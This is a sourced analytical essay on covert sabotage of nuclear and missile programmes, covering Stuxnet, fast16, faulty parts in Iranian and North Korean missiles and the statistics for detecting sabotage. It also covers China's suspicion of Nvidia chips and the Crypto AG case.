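The usual account of how such pumps reached Iran involves the Tinners, a Swiss family. Friedrich Tinner, a vacuum engineer, had worked with A. Q. Khan since the mid-1970s. Space War's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says the CIA recruited his son Urs in 2000. Urs brought in his father and younger brother, and they helped the agency sabotage equipment bound for Libya and Iran. In 2003 and 2004, IAEA inspectors found vacuum pumps in both countries that looked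 sound but did not work properly. They traced the pumps from their German maker, Pfeiffer Vacuum, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico.

Albright's Institute for Science and International Security thinks people have often exaggerated the Tinners' role. Its *A Note on Eli Lake's New Report* says that seven pumps sold to national laboratories in 2000 ended up in Iran and Libya. Only one went to Natanz, through a trading company in Dubai, and the institute does not know whether the Tinners were involved with any of the seven. One pump is a tiny share of the equipment in a plant with thousands of centrifuges, and none of these accounts links it to a broken machine.

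A sabotaged power supply may have done more harm. Space Daily reported that it failed at Natanz in 2006 and caused 50 centrifuges to explode. That is less than a third of one cascade of the size Iran was running there about a year later. In KUNC's *Inside the United States' Secret Sabotage of Iran* (2011), Albright also listed motors among the sabotaged parts.

Ian Stewart of King's College London, who had studied the tampering, said it had "clearly slowed things down". Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks*, a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes him. It also reports that, according to specialists, the aim was to do damage obscure enough to escape notice but extensive enough to cause random failures that seriously impede the programme. A struggling plant has random failures anyway, so the better the sabotage, the harder it is to identify as the cause. Iran has exhibited pressure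 sensors, industrial pumps and centrifuge parts that it said Western agents had altered. The exhibits suggest that Iran caught some altered units, but they don't indicate how many it missed.

### Slow damage at Natanz

Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, came in two versions. According to *Going Nuclear*, Zero Day's timeline of sabotage in Iran, the first version closed the exit valves on centrifuges in 2007, and the second made the centrifuges speed up and slow down in 2009 and 2010.

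The designers of the first version of Stuxnet seem to have limited the damage deliberately. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) explains that the worm attacked six of the 18 cascades in a module, or just under 1,000 of about 2,952 centrifuges. The institute does not know why the attackers spared the other twelve cascades. It suggests that limiting the attack let them damage many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. The worm also took over the monitoring system, so the operators did not see what was happening.

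The IR-1, Iran's first centrifuge model, often broke on its own, so the operators had an innocent explanation for the failures. The attackers also gave up less than the FBI had in Operation Intering, because they didn't have to supply working units to make a worm credible. They may still have had to deliver some equipment. Years later, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant reported that a Dutch engineer had brought contaminated equipment into Natanz and installed it on water pumps, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Stuxnet Mystery... Dutch Engineer Disrupted Iranian Uranium Enrichment*. An Iranian admission quoted in *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, also mentions software that the attackers "had installed in electronic parts". If these accounts are right, part of the operation relied on altered goods, as in the Soviet cases.

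Later attacks on Natanz were not disguised as wear and tear. The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021) reports that an explosion and fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant, and that another explosion and a blackout hit the site in April 2021. USIP's *Israeli Sabotage of Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that repairs after the second attack could take up to nine months. Iran knew within hours that something had gone badly wrong, blamed Israel and promised revenge. Slow damage avoids this, and it should also waste engineers' time on running bad machines and looking for the wrong cause, a loss that may show in the inspectors' figures.

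### What the inspectors counted

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, infer that the machines had broken. The number was larger than they expected even for such an unreliable model, and they conclude that Stuxnet "could have" caused the losses. They also note that the centrifuges had been performing poorly for some time.

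The timing supports them. The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* reports that Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in November 2010 that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". Iran does not usually publicise its nuclear problems, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. It doesn't show how many of the 1,000 centrifuges the worm broke, how many would have broken anyway, and how many Iran removed as a precaution.

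In *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack*, Warrick reports that IAEA cameras recorded workers dismantling more than a tenth of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges over about six months, and hundreds of replacements arriving. Axelrod and Iliev's figure of a fifth may count only the machines that were enriching uranium at the time. Warrick expected the next IAEA report to show that production had held steady or risen slightly over the year.

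The loss is hard to see in the output, probably because it was small. If 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges stand idle for six months, the plant loses a ninth of its capacity for that time, or roughly 20 days of full production. If Iran replaced the machines within two months, as Axelrod and Iliev believe, the loss was about a week. The real loss may have been greater, because surviving machines may have run badly and engineers had to hunt for the fault. But an outsider could easily overlook one week or even three weeks of lost production in a year's figures.

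Iran was also adding centrifuges, which complicates the comparison. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) noted from the IAEA's November 2010 report that average monthly production had risen, but that many more centrifuges were enriching by the end of the period. If a plant increases its output by 10 per cent while running 20 per cent more centrifuges, each one produces about 8 per cent less on average. The same IAEA report recorded a halt in enrichment of up to a week that November, and the institute speculated that Stuxnet might have been responsible.

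In a February 2011 update, Albright's institute called the effect of the Stuxnet attack "significant", according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Iran Times quotes more precise passages, according to which Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but did not stop or even delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

The best case for calling Stuxnet a success at denial is that export controls would have made each lost centrifuge hard to replace. The institute took the losses seriously partly because it estimated that Iran might have the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in all. Iran had already deployed 9,000, had lost perhaps 1,000 in routine operation and had now lost another 1,000. On these figures it could build 1,000 to 4,000 more, down from 2,000 to 5,000 before the latest losses. But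 Iran went on to install thousands more centrifuges and to develop newer models before the nuclear deal of 2015 limited the programme, so either it had more material than the institute thought or it found some elsewhere.

Jon Lindsay, then at the University of Toronto, rated the effect lower, writing that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". The Cato Institute, which quotes him, reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. That nearly tenfold increase is compatible with a delay of several months but rules out lasting denial.

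Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective*, goes further, calling the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She argues that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed and may have benefited Iran on balance. According to Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*, she reasons that the worm exposed weaknesses Iran would otherwise have missed, that production rose the following year, and that the world wrongly believed the programme had been set back. The first reason resembles the argument against Merlin, that a flaw teaches the target something. However, rising production is weak evidence that Stuxnet helped, since Iran was expanding the plant and would probably have produced more anyway.

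On this evidence, Stuxnet probably broke several hundred centrifuges or more, and set Iran back by between a few weeks of production and Axelrod and Iliev's figure of six months. It may also have had a political effect that the inspectors could not measure. According to the Belfer Center, many of President Obama's aides believed that 15 years of covert sabotage had played a critical part in persuading Iran to negotiate. They may be right, but Iran was also under severe economic sanctions at the time, and the effects of the two cannot be separated. According to the Hertie School, Lindsay now describes Stuxnet as part of two decades of covert campaigns, which makes it even harder to attribute a particular delay to a particular operation.

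### Software that falsified calculations

SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that the security firm SentinelOne has identified fast16, a sabotage program older than Stuxnet. Its name appears in hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency. Fast16 was designed to tamper with software for high-precision calculations. It could spread through a network by itself and silently change the results that engineers received. Engineers who relied on them might reject a good design or approve one that would break.

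Sabotaging simulations is closer to the false blueprints of the Farewell operation than to Stuxnet, because the victims damage their own project. The damage is also harder to measure, since inspectors can count broken centrifuges but not the designs that engineers abandoned because a simulation went wrong.

Commentators disagree about how much the discovery of fast16 proves. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says that the program was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that it was used against Iran. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) is more cautious about the target, calling it plausible that Iran relied on the kind of simulation software that fast16 could alter. It cites a public reference in which Iranian scientists acknowledged using one such package, LS-DYNA. This shows that there was an opportunity to sabotage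 Iranian simulations, but not that fast16 ever ran on an Iranian computer.

The 2005 date also doesn't establish when fast16 was used. SecurityWeek says that attackers used it that year, but *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, from the Chinese security firm Antiy, describes 2005 as the year in which somebody compiled the sample, or turned its code into a runnable program. Antiy praises SentinelOne's technical work but accuses it of publishing to suit an American campaign of psychological warfare in the Middle East. Antiy has its own national loyalties, but they don't undermine its point about the date. A compilation date shows when the program existed, and investigators would need an infected machine or a falsified result to show when it did any harm. At present, fast16 is good evidence that some state could corrupt engineering calculations two decades ago, but it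 is not evidence that doing so delayed any weapons programme.

### Faulty parts in Iran's rockets

For missiles, the public evidence consists mostly of launches. According to The New York Times' *U.S. Revives Secret Program to Sabotage Iranian Missiles and Rockets* (2019), the Bush administration created a programme to slip faulty parts and materials into Iran's aerospace supply chains. It was active early in Obama's presidency and had eased by 2017, when Mike Pompeo took over the CIA and revived it. More than half a dozen current and former officials who had worked on the programme told the newspaper that its key idea was to spoil test launches, because Iran would hesitate to mass-produce a missile that had failed its tests.

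Their account supports Gus Weiss on one point, that export controls create openings for sabotage. UN sanctions had pushed Iran towards black markets and middlemen, which two former officials said the CIA found comparatively easy to penetrate.

The paper's main evidence that sabotage worked is Iran's high rate of launch failures. Eight of the 12 orbital rockets Iran had launched since 2008 had failed, or 67 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of similar launches worldwide. At the worldwide rate, Iran would have expected fewer than one failure in 12 launches, so chance can't explain eight.

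But the worldwide figure for the 2010s mostly reflects experienced countries and companies flying established rockets. The same article shows a failure rate of 58 per cent for the 1950s, when everyone was inexperienced. If Iran's true rate was 58 per cent, it would have eight or more failures in 12 launches about 38 per cent of the time, and sabotage would not be needed to explain its record. The 1950s are not a perfect comparison either, because Iran could learn from decades of other people's work but could not get the best components.

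Jonathan McDowell, a Harvard astronomer who tracks launches, told the paper that Iran's record was not great but not out of the ordinary, "especially given the sanctions", which made parts harder to get. This makes it harder to credit sabotage for the failures, because sanctions also force a country to use inferior components, which are more likely to fail. An engineer who finds a cracked valve in the wreckage may be unable to tell whether a CIA front company weakened it or a smuggler supplied the best part he could get.

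The officials conceded that they could not measure their success precisely. Getting faulty parts into a foreign programme can take years, and they typically could not know whether a particular rocket contained them. The exception was a short-range Iranian-made missile that landed in Baghdad's Green Zone, the fortified government district, and did not explode. A former senior official said that experts took it apart and found an American-sabotaged component inside.

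This is better evidence than a failure rate because it shows that at least one altered unit passed Iran's checks and ended up in a finished weapon. It is still weak evidence of delay. The official did not say publicly whether the part had caused the failure. The experts also could not compare the dud with missiles that worked, because a missile that explodes destroys most of the evidence of what was inside it.

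Whatever the programme did to Iran's tests, it did not deny Iran the technology to mass-produce working ballistic missiles. In October 2024 Iran fired about 200 of them at Israel in one night. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* estimates that about 10 per cent failed, using officials' statements and a count of launch failures in videos that its researchers matched to places in Iran. Iran might have had the missiles earlier without any sabotage, and more successful sabotage might have left it with fewer or less reliable ones.

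### North Korea's failed tests

The New York Times' *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017) says that the Bush administration put defects into North Korea's supply chain for missile parts, and that Obama ordered stronger cyber and electronic strikes in early 2014. The strikes were meant to disable missiles before or just as they lifted off, an approach the Pentagon calls "left of launch". Advocates believed the strikes had delayed by several years North Korea's ability to threaten American cities.

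As proof, the paper pointed to the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile with a failure rate of 88 per cent. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken*, a follow-up from April 2017, explains that this means seven failures in eight tests, compared with a usual rate of 5 to 10 per cent for development flights. It also points to the timing, since countries normally fail often at first and then improve, whereas North Korea had made reliable missiles for decades before its failures multiplied.

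*Is the US Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles* (Lewis, 2017) replied that the failures looked alarming only because people were counting the wrong launches. North Korea had fired 66 missiles since the start of 2014, and 51 had succeeded. Of the 15 failures, 12 came from four systems that it had never flown before. The older Scuds and Nodongs, which it planned to use against American forces in South Korea and Japan, were working well. Any American hacking was therefore not stopping most of the missiles that North Korea would use first.

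Lewis attributes five failures to the Musudan and two to an unidentified intercontinental missile. The total is seven, so he may be assigning to a second missile two launches that the press counted as Musudans. With so few tests, the choice matters, because it changes the record from seven failures in eight tests of one missile to five in six for the Musudan and two in two for the other.

| Launches | Failures | Failure rate | Source |
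|---|---|---|---|
| Musudan, 2016 | 7 of 8 | 88% | Honolulu Star-Advertiser |
| All North Korean missiles, 2014 to April 2017 | 15 of 66 | 23% | Lewis |
| First US Redstone missiles | 9 of 10 | 90% | Lewis |
| Iranian orbital rockets, 2008 to February 2019 | 8 of 12 | 67% | The New York Times |
| Orbital rockets worldwide, 1950s | not given | 58% | The New York Times |
| Orbital rockets worldwide, 2010s | not given | 5% | The New York Times |

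The Redstone, America's first large rocket, later earned the nickname "Old Reliable". Its first few launches are a better comparison for the Musudan's than the average modern test flight, because both rockets were new designs. 38 North's *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan* (2016) adds that North Korean rockets almost never work the first time. The first Nodong apparently blew up on the pad, and several later types failed on their first flights. This weakens the argument from timing, because North Korea's missiles were reliable when its engineers built designs they already understood and failed when they started on several new ones at once.

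How strongly a run of failed tests points to sabotage depends on how often the missile would have failed anyway. If a new missile fails in 10 per cent of tests without interference, seven or more failures in eight would occur by chance less than once in a million such series. If it fails in 60 per cent of tests without sabotage and 80 per cent with it, seven failures in eight are about four times as likely with sabotage as without, which is some evidence of sabotage but far from conclusive. If the rate without sabotage is 75 per cent, the ratio drops to about 1.3, and the tests provide almost no evidence either way. The Musudan also attracted attention because it failed so often. Some missile in any group of new ones will have the worst record, so a fair test would have to choose the missile before the launches.

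Some analysts doubt that hackers could have reached the Musudan. Schiller and Hayes (2017), in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests*, argue that if the missile derives from the Soviet R-27, as many believe, it probably has a mechanical guidance system from the 1960s with no software to attack. Even if its guidance were modern, the Americans would have needed detailed knowledge of the code and a way to insert their own. Schiller and Hayes wonder whether officials leaked the story to frighten North Korea or to influence the new president.

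Their argument is convincing about malicious software in the missile's guidance, but it does not cover a bad valve or a contaminated alloy. John Schilling, an expert on North Korean missiles, was also sceptical of the cyber claims and said imported parts and supplies would be an easier target. The methods that most excited the press may therefore have been the least important. There are no public failure figures for the older programme of faulty parts.

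Even if sabotage did ruin the Musudan, it did not stop North Korea's long-range missiles. In March 2017 North Korea successfully tested a different engine. 38 North's *Surpass the Cutting Edge* (2024) explains that engines of this series power the Hwasong-12 and the intercontinental Hwasong-14, 15 and 17. The Hwasong-14 first flew in July 2017. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether it would have built these missiles sooner with a working Musudan, or whether the failures pushed it towards a better engine.

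High failure rates have also persisted. CSIS puts the failure rate of a later North Korean satellite launcher, the Chollima-1, at 75 per cent, and attributes it to a design still under development, poor quality control, or both.

### Claims from Tehran

Iran has recently made more claims about rigged imports, but few can be checked. In August 2023 it accused Israel of supplying faulty connectors for its ballistic missiles. The state television report did not say when the authorities had found the parts or whether any had gone into a missile, according to Associated Press' *Iran accuses Israel of supplying potentially exploding parts for ballistic missile program*. One Iranian defence official said that the scheme had been in preparation for nearly a decade and would have caused $19 million in damage, Amwaj.media reports. Some experts noticed that the parts resembled Russian ones, which might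 mean that Israel had infiltrated a Russian supply line.

An article from Iran International, an outlet associated with the Iranian opposition, suggested instead that officials had bought fake or defective parts on the black market and then presented the failure as an intelligence success. A government that buys from smugglers has good reason to say it foiled a plot. It may also have reason to play down sabotage. According to the International Crisis Group, a senior Revolutionary Guards officer claimed after the 2019 New York Times story that Iran had known of the tampering for years and had strengthened its missiles in time, so the Americans had achieved nothing.

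Mohammad Javad Zarif, then Iran's vice president, said that colleagues had bought a centrifuge platform for the atomic energy organisation and found explosives inside it, as JNS's *Iran claims Israel rigged uranium centrifuges with explosives* reports. He did not make clear when this happened. If the story is true, Iran found the bomb before it went off, so the bomb cannot have delayed enrichment much, except through the searches that followed.

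### What a sound test needs

To show that sabotage caused failures, an investigator first needs a baseline, the rate at which the same equipment fails when nobody has tampered with it. The best comparison would be another country flying a similar design at a similar stage of development. North Korea is a possible comparison for Iran because it developed the Nodong engine, which Iran used in most of its long-range missiles and all its space launchers. But the United States may have tampered with North Korea's parts too, which would raise the baseline failure rate and hide some of the effect of sabotage in Iran.

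Even with a perfect baseline, there may be too few launches to detect sabotage. An investigator would need about 33 launches to distinguish a failure rate of 60 per cent without sabotage from a rate of 80 per cent with it, assuming a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. At the rate at which Iran launched orbital rockets between 2008 and 2019, that many launches would take about 30 years, and the design would have changed by then.

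The investigator would need fewer launches if he knew which rockets contained altered parts, because he could compare them with rockets of the same type that had none. This would allow for sanctions, bad welding and inexperience, which affect both groups. The CIA presumably knows what it altered and when it shipped the goods, but its former officials say that they usually could not trace them as far as the launch pad. Unless the share of altered parts is known, a high failure rate could mean that a few of them caused many failures, or that none arrived and the failures had other causes.

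The target's own records would supply much of the missing evidence. Iran's accident reports should show whether engineers traced a failure to a purchased component, how long they stopped work, and whether they had a sound replacement in stock. Maintenance logs from Natanz would show how many of the 1,000 centrifuges were failing before the second version of Stuxnet arrived. The original schedules matter just as much, because a rocket explosion may not delay a programme if its schedule allowed for several.

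## What a target does once it suspects tampering

If engineers suspect that their failing equipment was tampered with, they or their government must decide what to do with it and whether to order more. Gus Weiss expected that if the Soviets discovered the Farewell sabotage, they would reject everything the KGB had collected, which would have made exposure a second success. Weiss wrote that they did not find out, and if he was right, the operation never tested his prediction. China offers a better test. Since 2025 its government has questioned, discouraged and held back American AI chips, although nobody has publicly shown that anyone tampered with them.

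### What each response costs

A target that throws away sound equipment immediately loses the money it paid and all the work the equipment would have done. Throwing a machine away is also a drastic step when it seems to be running well.

Most buyers who suspect tampering would probably rather test the equipment. Testing takes time and may miss a fault that appears late, but engineers who spend a year searching foreign machines for hidden changes come to know the machines better, which makes it easier to repair and copy them.

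The target can also change suppliers. If a competitor sells equally good equipment, the target loses little beyond the cost of switching, while the saboteur loses both the supply channel and the intelligence that came through it. But the target still depends on foreign suppliers, and the next smuggler may work for the same intelligence service as the last.

Officials who need someone to blame may punish the middleman. This removes a false supplier if he was involved in the sabotage, but if he wasn't, they lose a useful smuggler, frighten other smugglers into charging more, and go on buying from the saboteur.

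The drawbacks of making the equipment at home are greatest at first, because the buyer may spend years using worse and more expensive goods. If it succeeds, the exporting state can no longer withhold the goods or tamper with them.

### Who can afford to walk away

Buyers with the same suspicion can make different decisions because their alternatives differ. Suppose, leaving prices aside, that a sound imported unit is worth 100 to a buyer and an altered one does 200 of damage. If the buyer believes that a share s of the units are altered, the expected value of each unit is 100 − 300s. The buyer should refuse the units once that falls below the value of the best alternative.

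| Value of the best alternative | Share he must believe altered before refusing | Loss from refusing a sound unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no industry, no other supplier) | 33% | 100 |
| 40 | 20% | 60 |
| 70 | 10% | 30 |
| 90 (strong home industry) | 3% | 10 |

The table poses a problem for Weiss because the buyers who would lose most by refusing have good reason to keep buying, so a slight suspicion drives away those who lose least. Testing makes refusal even less likely for a buyer with no alternative. If he thinks a third of the units are altered but can find and discard those at a cost of 10 for each unit tested, he still gets about 57 per unit on average. A buyer whose own factories make a product worth 70 will prefer his own product.

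Refusing the import may also improve the domestic alternative. If the import is worth 100, and a domestic product worth 70 gains 10 a year once it has the orders, the buyer loses 30 in the first year, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. After that he no longer needs the import.

Weiss, who called the Soviets "a suspicious lot", could reply that their officials did not calculate like this. An inspector whom the state might punish for approving a bad chip, but not for rejecting a good one, has a strong reason to reject any chip he suspects. That is plausible for a single inspector but less plausible for the ministry that needed the computer, since the Soviet Union was years behind in electronics and had little to replace it with.

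### The H20 and Nvidia's reply

Nvidia designed the H20, a data-centre chip, to comply with American export rules. In April 2025 Washington required a licence for it anyway, and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no ‘kill switches and backdoors'*. In July the company said it would resume sales because the United States had promised to lift the restriction.

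China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that on 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20 chip's security risks and supply supporting documents. The regulator cited Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, its stated reasons were that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was already "mature".

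Neither reason shows that an H20 could do either thing. A bill proposes what future chips should do, and engineers can know how to build a function without having put it in a product. An open debate in Washington was enough to raise the suspicion, without any known failure.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches and should have none. A backdoor is a hidden way past a device's security, and a kill switch is a built-in means of disabling a device remotely or under set conditions. Reber accepted optional software that lets customers find or wipe their own devices, because the customers control it. He compared a hardware kill switch to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

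The denial may well be true, but it can't have done much to reassure a suspicious regulator, because a firm secretly helping an intelligence service would issue the same one. American firms have given such help before, as Texas Instruments reportedly did with the chip-testing machine in Rotterdam. There is also little public evidence against the denial. In *Kill switch*, a column in India's Business Standard, Sharma (2026) is generally alarmed about kill switches but concedes that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to remotely disabling customers' chips over an export violation.

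China discouraged firms from using the H20 but did not ban it outright. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the authorities had sent notices to a range of firms by 12 August. The notices were most forceful about using the chip for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

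In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip. American officials then approved shipments faster than Chinese officials let the chips in. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reports that H200 deliveries were still negligible in mid-July.

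By then Beijing had begun to relent. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they specified how many they wanted and why. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

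The rest, about 600,000 H200s, had piled up in Hong Kong by early November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Because of the shortage, Chinese firms were paying more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s on the mainland's unofficial market at the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

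On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter just ended, but that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the halt. Beijing's restraint may have been the reason, but the Trump administration had also moved the day before to tighten its scrutiny of chip exports.

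Anyone who wanted China to have fewer H200s might see this as the second success Weiss promised. China's own government was keeping sound chips out of its data centres, although the United States had not, as far as anyone knows, altered any. The success would be limited because Beijing could still admit the chips in Hong Kong. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers were getting orders that might have gone to Nvidia. James judges that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already captured the market.

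### Security or protection?

Beijing's restraint supports Weiss's argument only if suspicion of tampering caused it. A government might also keep out chips that have not been tampered with to give its own chipmakers customers, or to avoid relying on a supplier that another government can cut off. These motives would lead to different rules.

If officials mainly feared hidden functions, they would restrict foreign chips most tightly in sensitive work, however good the domestic substitutes were. The notices of August 2025 fit this motive. The arrangement of July 2026 looks more like an attempt to help domestic chipmakers by admitting foreign chips only for work that Chinese chips could not yet do. CNA, citing the technology publication The Information, says that officials were prepared to allow fewer than 200,000 H200s for training AI models but wanted firms to favour Chinese processors for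 inference, or running trained models. Fear of a kill switch would not explain this distinction, since a kill switch would be no safer in a training cluster than in a server that answers users' questions. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts as saying that Beijing aimed to relieve a training bottleneck temporarily and was still pursuing self-sufficiency.

The rule that most of the chips stay abroad keeps suspect hardware off Chinese territory and reserves the mainland market for Chinese products, so either could be its purpose.

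Chinese buyers don't seem very afraid of Nvidia's chips. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. In October, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research for the Chinese military, bought two H200s through a Chinese supplier, according to Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The chips were for its management school, so the purchase is little evidence of what weapons laboratories do. But the university had rented time on H200s and older Nvidia chips under five contracts that year. If Beijing has a strict security ban, institutions close to the armed forces are not consistently following it.

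The fear of being cut off is easy to confuse with the fear of tampering, but the two call for different responses. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence. A government that worries only about losing future supplies should stockpile foreign chips while it can, because those already delivered will keep running. One that fears a kill switch should avoid stockpiling, because all the chips could stop on the same day. Beijing left hundreds of thousands of chips in Hong Kong, so a fear of losing supplies can't fully explain its behaviour. It may have feared a kill switch, but it admitted foreign chips for training and steered firms to Chinese ones for inference, which is more like what a government protecting an industry would do.

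Diplomacy may have mattered too. Chen's *For Nvidia* points out that the regulator summoned the company days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington had approved H20 sales. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that in November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused the United States of "economic coercion" through export controls, a complaint about withheld technology rather than tampering.

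Security was probably a real concern for government systems in 2025, but protecting domestic industry and reducing dependence explain more of what China did in 2026. Suspicion of tampering still gave officials a legal ground for discouraging chips that Chinese companies wanted. A proven case would give them a much stronger one and make it harder for Alibaba and ByteDance to argue for imports.

American procedures could also add to the suspicion. Nvidia's manufacturer assembles the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China must pass through the United States so the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms*. The licence conditions also require a third party to test the chips there for performance and security, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Washington presents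 the conditions as safeguards, but a wary buyer might see the detour as a chance for someone to tamper with the chips.

### The exporters' objection

Nvidia's case against hidden controls extends beyond China. Its chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and supercomputers around the world, and a secret control in all of them would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would look for. Reber writes that the law rightly requires companies to fix weaknesses rather than create them, and that embedding such controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

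Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but officials could read them with a key kept for that purpose. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and he says the mere existence of official access undermined users' confidence. However, the government had announced that access, so Clipper is better evidence of how customers treat a backdoor they know about than of what happens when they discover a secret one.

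The argument about hackers applies to a function built into every chip. It applies less to an intelligence service that alters one consignment on its way to a smuggler, because that doesn't make a hospital's scanner in Munich easier to attack. The argument about trust applies to both, because the hospital can't easily check that its chips differ from the smuggler's. If one case became public, customers everywhere would trust Nvidia's assurances much less, and foreign competitors would remind every customer of it, including governments allied with the United States. Sharma's column shows how easily suspicion arises. With no proven case to cite, he warns readers in India, which is not an American adversary, that the next chips they import may contain a hidden kill switch.

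Advocates of sabotage are asking companies to risk far more than the operation itself could be worth in sales. Operation Intering sold a few million dollars' worth of altered goods, while Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China brought in $2.4 billion in a single quarter. Advocates can answer that allies buy openly, with contracts and warranties, that nobody has a motive to cheat them, and that after the exploding pagers in Lebanon every government already knows a state can rig imported electronics. But if companies did lose sales, the agency that ordered the tampering would not have to make up the loss.

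### Crypto AG: suspicion without a boycott

Crypto AG offers a partial test of the exporters' prediction, because the company was under suspicion for decades. National Security Archive (2020) traces its link with American intelligence to 1951, when its founder, Boris Hagelin, reached a "gentlemen's understanding" about the company's machines with the American codebreaker William Friedman. The CIA later owned the company jointly with West German intelligence, and Daily Herald reports that the agency boasted in a history of the arrangement that foreign governments were "paying good money" to have their secrets read.

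Argentina became suspicious after the Falklands War of 1982, in which the United States had passed intelligence to Britain. According to *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), Crypto AG sent one of its cryptologists to Buenos Aires. He told the Argentines that the Americans had probably broken an old speech scrambler but that Argentina's main cipher machine was unbreakable, and the Argentines kept buying from the company. Crypto AG could send a plausible expert from an established firm to answer a complaint, whereas the FBI could not send its Austrian to Sofia to do the same.

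In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who did not know who owned the firm, and held him for nine months until the company paid about $1 million. He then told the Swiss press about his suspicions. Miller reports that Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia suspended or cancelled contracts, but that Iran almost immediately resumed buying from the firm that had sabotaged its equipment.

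According to The Daily Beast, West German intelligence left the Crypto AG partnership in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, while the CIA stayed until it sold the firm's assets in 2018. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the Americans had rigged the firm's machines, but the business lasted for more than 20 years after that report. When the documents came out in February 2020, Schneier (2020) remarked in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that this wasn't really news.

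Many of Crypto AG's customers kept buying despite repeated warnings because they had few alternatives. The firm sold to countries that had chosen not to develop their own cipher equipment, while the Soviet Union and China avoided it and relied on their own technology, according to The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals* (2020).

The Crypto AG case probably understates the danger of suspicion to a saboteur, because the firm's machines, unlike altered chips, did not break down. It also doesn't show how customers treat a firm once they have proof of tampering, because the CIA had sold the firm two years before the disclosure. But it weakens the assurance that allies have nothing to fear, since The Diplomat reports that the Americans used the firm to tap the communications of allies as well as adversaries.

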